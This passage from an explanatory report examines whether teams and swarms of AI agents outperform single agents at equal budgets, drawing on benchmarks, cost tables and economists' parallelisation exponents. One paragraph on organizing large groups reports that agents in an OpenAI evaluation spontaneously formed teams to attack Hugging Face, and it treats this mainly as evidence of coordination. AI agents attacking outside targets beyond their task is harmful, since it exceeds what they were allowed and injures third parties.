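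Outdated lessons also have the advantage of a good record. If a lesson worked 200 times before a website changed, it must fail 200 times in a row before its average success rate falls to 50%. A hundred agents that each use it once a day would reach that point in two days, while a single agent would need more than six months. The larger group therefore discovers the change much sooner if its agents record their failures, but it wastes the same number of runs. If the store counted only the last 20 uses, ten failures would lower the rate to 50%.

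### What the remedies cost

Delayed sharing gives agents time to explore before they see one another's results. In an experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, cited by He and colleagues, groups that communicated intermittently could do better than groups in constant contact. But delay also holds back useful discoveries. If a hundred agents share only every ten days, a discovery waits about five days on average. If that discovery would save each agent an hour a day, the group loses roughly 500 hours of work to the wait. Delay can also waste computation. In the slot-machine problem that Hillel and colleagues studied, a hundred players who communicate only once learn only about 10 times as fast as one player.

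It can be worth keeping some experience separate. Agents in debates often abandoned correct answers to join a wrong majority, and the small models in the SAPO experiment learned less when three-quarters of their training questions came from others than when half did. But separate subgroups duplicate work. In the model with 1,000 possible lessons, each member of a group of a hundred knows 994 of them. If the same agents form ten isolated groups of ten, each knows only 401. Occasional exchanges recover some of that loss, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment, but they also let errors spread.

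With recorded provenance, each entry records where it came from, including which earlier entries its author had read. The group can then ignore a confirmation from an agent that had already read the lesson. But only agents working without the lesson can provide new independent confirmations, so some of the group must give up its benefit. Provenance also depends on accurate records. When a system has to guess who copied whom, it can reject most true claims and still miss reworded copies, as in the tests by Li and colleagues.

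Expiry removes lessons that are old or no longer work. Deleting by age requires no judgment about whether a lesson is true, but agents then have to rediscover the good lessons it removes. Deleting by performance keeps more good lessons but needs a reliable measure of success. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, this method backfired in the network-attack task when a language model judged success.

Using several remedies together can prevent a group from ever agreeing. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), either limited information or strong initial beliefs could keep scientists working on different theories long enough to find the better one. With both, they disagreed indefinitely. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* similarly warns that mechanisms that preserve diversity can delay agreement on a successful theory. A group of agents that explores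 separately therefore also needs a rule for when to stop, such as a fixed budget for each line of work or a test result strong enough to end the search.

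## Does a team beat one agent given the same budget?

A team uses computation to keep lines of work separate, exchange results and check them. A single agent could use that computation on the task instead. With thousands of agents, this alternative is mostly theoretical, because one agent would need about 82 years to do what 10,000 agents do in three days. But one agent can realistically replace a team of four by doing their work in turn, and many users would gladly wait four hours instead of one for a better or cheaper result. A small team therefore has to beat a single agent at a matched budget to show that teamwork itself is worth the computation it uses.

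### What the budget has to cover

Teams often use far more tokens than a single agent, which may be the whole reason they do better. Anthropic reports that token use alone explains 80% of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance, as Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) note in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*

Token costs can also grow faster than the team, because agents read one another's messages. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found quadratic growth in teams whose members speak in turn and read the whole conversation each time. With n agents and T rounds, there are nT messages. Whoever writes message number j first reads the j − 1 earlier ones, so the total number of messages read is

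0 + 1 + 2 + … + (nT − 1) = nT(nT − 1)/2

The table shows the result for three rounds, the default in these experiments.

| Agents | Messages written | Messages read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 66 |
| 8 | 24 | 276 |

Eight agents write 8 times as much as one but read 92 times as much. If each message has 500 tokens and the provider charges GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices of $20 per million tokens written and $4 per million read, the conversation costs 22 times as much with eight agents as with one. It costs about 10 times as much if the provider charges a tenth of the read price for earlier messages it has already processed. A team whose members report only to a leader avoids the quadratic growth in reading, although each member still has to read its own instructions and the background to the task.

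The comparison also depends on which tokens are counted. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mainly have counted repeated reading of the same instructions against the team. They matched tokens written instead, which favors the team more than matching cost would.

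### When one agent is already strong

The largest controlled comparison covers 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) released it as a preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving all five the same tools and computation budget. In one kind of team, the members worked separately and pooled their outputs. The other three had a coordinator, direct messages between members, or both.

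How well the single agent did was the best guide to whether a team would help. Yang and Shi explain how the threshold follows from the fitted model. With both variables on a standardized scale, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's performance. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%. Below that, extra agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

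On two benchmarks for software and command-line work, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The full model picked the best design in 87% of the configurations held out from the fit. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining only about 37% of their variation (cross-validated R² = 0.373). The term behind the 45% threshold also loses its statistical significance after a correction for related configurations. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and don't claim that it is universal.

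Chance can produce a threshold like this even if teamwork has no effect. Each of the 16 cases used only 20 tasks. Suppose that a single agent and a team can both solve half of all such tasks. Each measured score will typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points. The team will seem to lose 10 points on average when the single agent happens to score 60%, and to gain 10 when it scores 40%. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks, but their results were too variable to show whether stronger models gain less from teamwork.

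Kim and colleagues also found that teams made more errors than single agents. When the members worked separately and nobody checked their outputs, errors in the record of the work were 17.2 times as common. With a coordinator, they were 4.4 times as common. According to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, an earlier version of the study with 180 configurations found that single agents completed about three times as many tasks per token as teams with a coordinator, and nearly five times as many as teams with both a coordinator and direct messages.

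### Small teams that failed to pay for themselves

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same number of model calls to improve their instructions. The team had a planner, an agent that acted and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team solved 103 and the single agent 101, a difference easily explained by chance, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The automatic search for better instructions left the planner's and critic's instructions empty, and the critic never changed what the acting agent did. On a shopping task, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245.

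The result is weak evidence about teams of stronger models or teams whose members explore different options, because only one member of this team could act, and the others could only give advice from the same small model.

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service, where an agent must follow company policy and change the right records. In their team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. In two combinations of model and type of service, the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain from using a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single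 agent's score, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

Part of the loss probably comes from the team's design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three-quarters of its orders to change records. The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. In one combination, the team and the single agent tied with one model as the customer, but the team won by 10 points with another.

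Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy peaks at an intermediate number of agents. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. They had padded every conversation to the same length with filler text, so longer conversations alone can't explain the decline. But the test had only 17 questions, each asked three times. The scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so chance could easily produce this rise and fall. Firmer evidence that a team can be too large comes from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy in logical reasoning fell by 27 points between one agent and eight. Li and colleagues found that smaller models tended to get steadily worse as agents joined.

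### Subagents that help to write software

Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex let a main agent delegate parts of a job to subagents. Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of delegation on two sets of 30 randomly chosen programming tasks. In NL2Repo, an agent writes a Python library from a description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program it can run but whose code it can't read. The score is the share of hidden tests passed.

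| Model and benchmark | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents always raised the average score, but one task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained with GPT-6.1 Sol. Two runs of the same setup with GPT-5.6 Sol typically differed by about 7 points on a task. At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent averaged 67.6%, while the team had produced nothing that passed a test. Costs for the newer models are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so differences in cost reflect token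 use.

Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points. A single agent often stopped as soon as its own checks passed, even when those checks covered little. For example, one agent rebuilt a database tool without connecting it to a database. The researchers then added one sentence telling the single agent to explore the original program thoroughly before writing code. This raised its score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents cost 275% more. But the median gain was only 1.3 points with the sentence and 4.9 with subagents, so a few large improvements account for much of the sentence's effect.

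### Teams that did better than a matched single agent

The best evidence for small teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. Understanding AI cites it as a possible exception to the view that swarms only save time. The agents all ran on the same model, had no assigned roles and wrote findings, failures and scores to a shared directory. Each agent had to claim a different approach at the start. It could adopt another agent's approach only if that approach had clearly scored better, and it had to keep some variation of its own.

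They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules for themselves. A game counted as solved if at least one agent cleared every level.

| Agents | Solved, best of separate agents | Solved, team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | – |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

A team of five solved 16 times as many games as one agent, a super-linear exponent of 1.7. The figure for one agent is derived from the results for individual games. Matching the team's success rate would take 33 separate agents, which would use 4.9 times as many tokens. However, two games account for 33 of the five-agent teams' 40 successes, and the exponent between three agents and five was only 1.1.

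The way success is measured partly explains the steep growth. An agent has to clear between six and ten levels in a row, so a modest advantage from sharing at each level can greatly increase the number of complete solutions. If sharing raised the chance of clearing each of six levels from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of clearing all six would rise more than 11-fold, from 0.4% to 4.7%. In the experiment, the team of five was 1.2 times as likely as the best of five separate agents to get within five levels of the end, but 3.6 times as likely to finish.

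These figures compare a team with agents that each had the same budget. Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, but only on two games where communication had helped. On LP85, the team solved 65% of its attempts and the single agent solved none. On SB26, the team solved 15%, the best of five separate agents solved about 8%, and the single agent solved none. When five agents shared one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than the single agent on both games, so each agent needs enough of the budget to find something worth sharing.

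*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhancement of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) found a similar effect of team size in physics. Groups of agents searched for ways to strengthen an unusual insulating state of matter. On one physical model, five agents that shared results reached a score of 12.1 with the same number of tokens that two isolated agents used to reach 1.0. On another, the scores were 3.4 and 3.2. Groups of 18 and 48 agents eventually did better than isolated ones, but they did worse at the same number of tokens.

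Teams also beat agents working alone on a packing problem, in which agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into a small rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5% of the area on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents, which had the same total working time. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most other pieces, but its program was slow. Another agent read the proposal and wrote a faster version, and a third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. An agent working alone also tried the rule but didn't make it work as well in the time available.

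In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a supervising agent reorganize the team whenever progress stalled. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Given equal numbers of tokens, the team wrote a kernel for running one of DeepSeek's models that reached 74% of the speed of an expert's version, while a single agent's kernel reached 51%. In another test, with $300 each, the team reached 2.13 times the reference speed and the single agent 1.65 times. In a third, with $200 each, they were nearly level. These results are the best of only two runs, so luck may account for some of the difference.

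Better sharing led to one turning point in that work. An early group had recommended a promising technique in its report, but three later groups ignored it because it wasn't in the shared notes. The supervisor then assigned an agent to collect earlier findings into one plan, and the technique soon worked. But some of the "teams" had only one agent doing the programming, so the advantage may come partly from supervision and good notes, which a single programmer could also have.

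*SwarmBench* (2026) matched costs in dollars and let a single agent reason and revise until it had spent the team's average budget. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the team still did better on three of four tasks.

### Tasks that outgrow one agent's context

In principle, dividing a text among agents can't add information, because a message based on part of the text can't contain more information about the answer than that part does. An agent that made perfect use of the whole text should therefore do at least as well as any team with the same reasoning budget. Tran and Kiela, whose study Yang and Shi summarize, make this argument and found in experiments that a single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest.

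Real models overlook things in long texts, which gives teams a chance to do better. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the text. Dividing the work helped the agents find the relevant parts. The study covered only reasoning about text, so it doesn't show how teams compare when agents use tools.

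A long session can also be a poor use of a single agent's budget. When an agent's context window fills up, a coding product replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that after the first few summaries, agents improved no faster than they would have through separate attempts. On the same packing problem, with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions. A fair comparison for a team may therefore be a single agent that restarts from time to time.

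On three hard programs, Lyu and colleagues found that a new team did no better than a single agent restarted every three hours with an empty context, at equal cost. Both started from code that a single agent had been improving for 8 to 12 hours. Over the first hour, the restarted agent's new sessions improved the code faster than the old session did in all six comparisons. In one case, the old session spent an hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. New sessions read the notes and the manual, checked a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

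With GPT-5.6 Sol, a team that worked from the beginning on a program for comparing text files ended clearly ahead of a single agent at equal cost, and restarting the single agent in new sessions didn't close most of the gap. The single agent had put all 7,728 lines of code in one file, while the team had written 22 files. Dividing a program among agents can force them to give it a structure that makes later changes easier. But on another program, a compiler, the single agent ended ahead.

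Division can also make each agent's part small enough to solve. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, had language-model agents plan routes for robots that shared a floor. A single agent had to plan for all the robots at once, while each member of a three-agent team planned for three robots and left the other routes unchanged. If F(x) is the total cost of the plan x, including a penalty for collisions, and u is a new set of routes for the robots of agent b, the change in cost is

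f(u) = F(x with b's routes replaced by u) − F(x)

An agent can easily calculate how much its own robots will travel, but it also needs to know about collisions with other agents' robots. The system gave each agent the collisions found so far. The three-agent team found collision-free plans in every run with this information, but rarely without it. The team's plans were also better than the single agent's.

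Combining good proposals can make the plan worse. Suppose two robots are due to reach a doorway at the same moment. Either could avoid a collision by waiting for one step, but if both wait, they collide one step later. The coordinator therefore accepted a combination of changes only if the changes couldn't affect each other or if it had checked the combination as a whole.

On a larger task with robots on two floors, a team of six agents reached both quality thresholds in 19 of 20 runs. A single agent reached them in 9, and the best of six separate agents in 16. Most of the team's advantage over one agent therefore came from making more attempts. The team searched about twice as fast as one agent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.39. Ilin and Richtárik say their method isn't meant to save money.

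### Which tasks suit a team

Teams have the clearest advantage when agents can work on separate parts of a task. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could examine sales, costs and market data in parallel. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each crafting step changes which materials are available for the next, so an agent can't plan its part without knowing what the others have done.

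Only some stages of a project may divide well among agents. The Japanese trade site @IT, in *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026), describes a ProgramBench study by the AI company Cohere, in which a leader running on GPT-5.6 Sol assigned work to other agents. When the leader delegated every stage, the team scored 63.2% and cost $510 for all 200 tasks. When it delegated only research and planning, the team scored 63.6% and cost $249. A single agent with the same working instructions scored 57.7%. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), apparently the paper behind that article, reports that teams of strong agents cost 3 to 7 times as much as one agent, so the comparison doesn't show that a team would beat one agent given the same budget.

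Research divided well because each agent could examine a different part of the original program. Cohere also tested cheaper research agents and found that each ran the program about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams gave the leader more observations. With two research agents, the score was 1.9 points above the single agent's, and with sixteen it was 4.1 points above. The gain therefore grew roughly as the number of research agents raised to the power 0.37. Using more than four agents to write code slightly lowered the score. The extra agents brought in no new information, and each agent received a smaller part of the plan.

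Sometimes information is already split between agents, for example because they work for different organizations and can't share files, so they have to communicate. But a test that splits the information artificially doesn't show that a team is better than one agent. If four agents each hold a quarter of a list, they must communicate to sort it, while a single agent with the whole list could sort it alone. Leaving out that comparison would make the team look more useful than it is.

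Reliable feedback helps agents decide which of their teammates' ideas to adopt. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the games and optimization problems gave clear scores. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with less reliable signs of progress, two agents that communicated did no better than two separate attempts. But clear scores don't guarantee that a team will have an advantage. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), agents wrote programs to play video games and could see how far each program got. With equal limits on tokens and submissions, a team of four that reviewed one another's work reached 59.8% of the goal on average, compared with 65.2% for the best of four separate runs and 47.8% for a single run.

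*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) recommends combining teamwork with separate attempts by running several small teams and keeping the best result. Across 12 automatically scored tasks, a single team of ten scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten separate agents.

A team often adds less when the model is stronger. On the hard ProgramBench tasks, the gain from subagents shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agent checked its own work for longer. Park and colleagues likewise chose an older model for ARC-AGI-3 because newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed at it easily. A strong model can still benefit from a team when the task leaves room for improvement. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked together for 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognizes handwritten digits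 with 99.4% accuracy. Their best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution the researchers knew of.

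## What do hundreds or thousands of agents achieve together?

With large groups, it matters more whether the agents only finish sooner or also solve problems that smaller groups can't. The multi-agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, as described by Understanding AI, point mostly to speed. Scores rose most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

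As a hypothetical example of this pattern's drawback, suppose that N agents work N^0.6 times as fast as one and that a group's score depends only on its speed multiplied by its working time.

| Agents | Hours to reach the same score | Agent-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 124 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |

A hundred agents finish six hours sooner than ten but use 2.5 times as many agent-hours. They don't seem to solve problems that ten agents never would, because the smaller group eventually reaches the same score. A single agent's score may still level off below that of ten, however long the agent works, because Understanding AI mentions only groups of 10 and 30 catching up.

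Much of the gain from the first ten agents may come from extra attempts rather than sharing. If a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of ten separate attempts succeeds 97% of the time, which leaves almost nothing for the next ninety agents to add. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is only 10% with ten agents and 63% with a hundred. A test with few very hard problems will therefore make large groups look less useful than they could be on harder tests.

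Older Anthropic models scored a few points higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, when several agents worked together. In a table from R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. A group of agents running on Opus 4.8 thus did about as well as the stronger Mythos 5 alone. The table doesn't give the number of agents or their cost, so it provides little evidence about scaling.

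### The parallelisation exponent

Economists have a standard way to describe how research speeds up as people join. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones wrote the rate of technological progress as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. The parallelisation exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. When φ is below 1, the percentage growth produced by a fixed number of researchers slows as technology advances.

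Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, and he notes that this matches economists' estimates for human teams. A project that takes one agent time T takes N agents T/N^λ, so together they use N^(1 − λ) times as many agent-hours. With 1,000 agents, Ord's range gives a speed-up of 32 to 126. They use 32 times as many agent-hours as one agent if λ is 0.5, and 8 times as many if it is 0.7.

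Some forecasts of AI progress assume much higher values of λ. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has compared them with experimental results. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a super-linear λ of 1.38.

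| Assumption | λ | Speed-up, 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, lower value | 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Ord, upper value | 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.38 | 24 | 571 | about 13,700 |

The last row may exaggerate the disagreement, because "effective" labor can also grow when each researcher becomes more capable, which doesn't lead researchers to duplicate each other's work. But if the extra labor is only more copies of the same agent, the assumptions at the top and bottom of the table give results that differ by a factor of over 400 at 1,000 agents.

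### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest known research swarm worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Naam, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours.

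Noam Brown, who studies multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the unreleased model that the agents ran on. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as quoted by Understanding AI. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because runs with thousands of agents are expensive.

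Ord's range gives a rough idea of what the missing experiments would have found.

| Agents | Time if λ = 0.5 | Time if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 92 days |
| 1 | 1 year | 6.3 years |

On these figures, using 1,000 agents would have delayed the result by one to two weeks and saved half to two-thirds of the agent-hours. The calculation assumes that an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also holds for a stronger model and a much larger group. It also assumes that a lone agent would have succeeded eventually, which nobody has tested.

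Brown's low figure is consistent with a large speed-up. If a single agent would have needed at least a year, OpenAI had a result in September only because it used a swarm. But if a weaker model couldn't have found the solution with any number of agents, OpenAI also needed the stronger model to get a result at all. If both were necessary, a percentage can't divide the credit between them.

### Organizing a large group

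An earlier experiment suggested that gains flatten out. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Chen Qian and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents in networks called MacNet. As the networks grew, performance followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Later studies have mostly found the flat upper part of that curve. In the debates studied by Bertalanič and Fortuna, every team's performance had a ceiling, and the Opus 5.5 groups gained little after the tenth agent.

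Being able to communicate isn't enough to make a large population of agents a capable group. *Superminds Test* examined Moltbook, a social network with about two million AI agents. Together, the agents did no better than single strong models on hard reasoning tasks. Their discussions seldom went beyond one reply, so the agents rarely built on one another's work.

Software companies have tried to impose more structure. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, described his company's early attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). The agents had equal status and locked shared files while they used them. Twenty agents did the work of two or three because most were waiting. That corresponds to an exponent between 0.23 and 0.37. Cursor then separated planners, which divided the project into tasks, from workers, which carried them out.

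With this structure, a swarm built a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls it a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. The company then retried a task that the old swarm had struggled with, which was to rebuild the SQLite database program in Rust using only its documentation. These are a company's accounts of its own product, and we can't tell from a finished program how many of the agents were useful.

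Agents can also organize themselves. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face, forming teams and dividing up the work without being told to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, roughly 60 per agent. The incident is good evidence that large groups can coordinate, but there was no smaller group for comparison.

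### Training agents to cooperate

Until recently, companies trained reasoning models to work alone. Brown says messages from other agents disrupted these models' reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with a common objective and messaging tools. If poor cooperation causes much of the duplicated work, such training could raise λ.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, tested this idea with small models. In their method, four copies of a model work on the same problem, each with its own token limit. A copy can write to one colleague or to all of them, and decides for itself when to read its messages. Nobody assigns roles. All four then receive the same reward:

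R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's tokens used)

S is 1 if at least one agent finds the answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds earns 0.875 if it uses half its tokens and 0.75 if it uses all of them. Eight teams attempt each problem, and training makes the behavior of the better teams more likely.

In the first task, each agent received one number, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all of them. Teams trained with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first, and many never sent their own. The same problem could affect a shared store, where writing a useful lesson takes an agent's time and mostly benefits others.

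The trained teams also worked with more agents than they had in training. With eight agents, they solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. The ratio is so large mainly because the alternative had almost stopped working. It must have solved fewer than 4% of the problems, since the trained teams could solve at most 100%. With 16 agents, every method struggled.

Jha and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simple model. Suppose q is the probability that a message arrives and the recipient uses it correctly. An agent in a group of N then has everyone's number with probability q^(N − 1). With q = 0.95, that is 86% for four agents but 46% for sixteen. To stay at 86%, the failure rate per message would have to fall from 5% to 1% with sixteen agents, and to about one in 6,500 with a thousand. Large groups that need every member's contribution would therefore need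 extremely reliable communication, or a way to collect information in stages and check for missing pieces.

The second task resembles research more closely, because any agent can succeed alone. Each agent searched its own copy of a maze for an exit, and the team won when one agent found it. The doors appeared in the same order in every copy, so similar agents tended to search the same branches. Trained agents used messages to claim different branches, which cut repeated exploration by nearly half. Without messages, four agents' success rate was 19 percentage points lower.

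Six cooperating agents succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than the best of six agents trained separately. Four cooperating agents did nearly as well as six separate ones, and six did nearly as well as eight, so cooperation was equivalent to multiplying the number of agents by about 1.5 at four agents and 1.3 at six. If cooperation had raised the scaling exponent, this factor should have grown with the group. Instead, it shrank as separate agents also approached perfect success, which suggests that training gave the agents an advantage without changing how the benefit scaled.

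That conclusion is tentative. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. A large group of separate agents also solved the maze almost every time, so the experiment couldn't detect an advantage that appears only on harder problems. Without examples of successful exploration to start from, the cooperating agents had no significant advantage over separate ones.

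### How far can research be divided?

Even perfectly cooperative agents sometimes have to wait for one another. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, argues that no fixed exponent can hold for ever-larger groups (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity within ten minutes. However many engineers join, they still have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

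Jones's formula has no such limit. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, so enough of them could redesign the factory in a second. Trammell proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer: the researchers and their equipment, or the "parallelization technology" that divides their work and combines the results.

Suppose a project needs 200 one-day experiments, ten of which form a chain where each depends on the previous result. One agent needs 200 days. Twenty agents can at best finish in ten days, a speed-up of 20, and no larger group can do better. The exponent is 1 up to twenty agents and 0 after that. If a good simulator let agents replace the chain with two independent chains of five, the minimum would fall to five days and up to forty agents could be useful. Better tools can therefore raise the maximum speed-up, but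 someone has to invent them first.

Trammell counts the correlated biases of identical copies as another limit. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects this to change eventually, because developers can alter neural networks much more than anyone can alter a human brain. He also expects a large one-time gain when AI systems replace human researchers, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of education.

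Naam is more pessimistic about the hardest problem a group can solve. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but concludes that their ability to solve harder ones improves very slowly and may stop improving altogether. Both can be true at once. Suppose that problems come in levels of difficulty, and that each level takes ten times as long as the one below. In the time one agent needs for a problem at some level, N agents can solve a problem that is higher by

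λ × log₁₀(N) levels

With Ord's exponents, a thousand agents can solve problems 1.5 to 2.1 levels harder than one agent can. Linear scaling would give them 3 levels, and the super-linear exponent of 1.38 would give them about 4. On these assumptions, the speed-up grows as a power of the number of agents, but the difficulty of the problems they can solve grows only with its logarithm. Each further level takes at least ten times as many agents unless the exponent λ is above 1.

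Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic growth or less, though he says the data are sparse. He also notes that doubling output takes 4 times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2, and 1,024 times with 0.1.

One of his examples comes from OpenAI's own research, where the number of tokens per researcher grew 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, an exponent of about 0.1. This exponent doesn't measure the value of extra agents, because agents may have used many of the tokens to write better code or analyze results, and a shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments regardless of how many agents there are.

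### Can speed turn into capability?

In AI research, getting results sooner can lead to more capable agents. A swarm's experiments may improve the next model, though they don't make the swarm's own members smarter, as Understanding AI explains. Brown doubts that swarms will soon make AI research a hundred times as fast, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. With Ord's exponents, a threefold speed-up would take 5 to 9 times as many researchers, and a hundredfold speed-up 720 to 10,000 times as many. The experiments would also need enough chips, and each would still take time to finish.

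Faster research could then feed on itself. Suppose that better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so that L in Jones's formula grows in step with A. The rate of progress becomes proportional to A^(λ + φ), and the percentage growth rate to

A^(λ + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates whenever λ + φ is above 1. With λ = 0.7, for example, extra researchers have strongly diminishing returns, but growth still accelerates if φ = 0.5. It slows down if φ = 0.2. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, therefore doesn't require super-linear scaling among agents. It depends just as much on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

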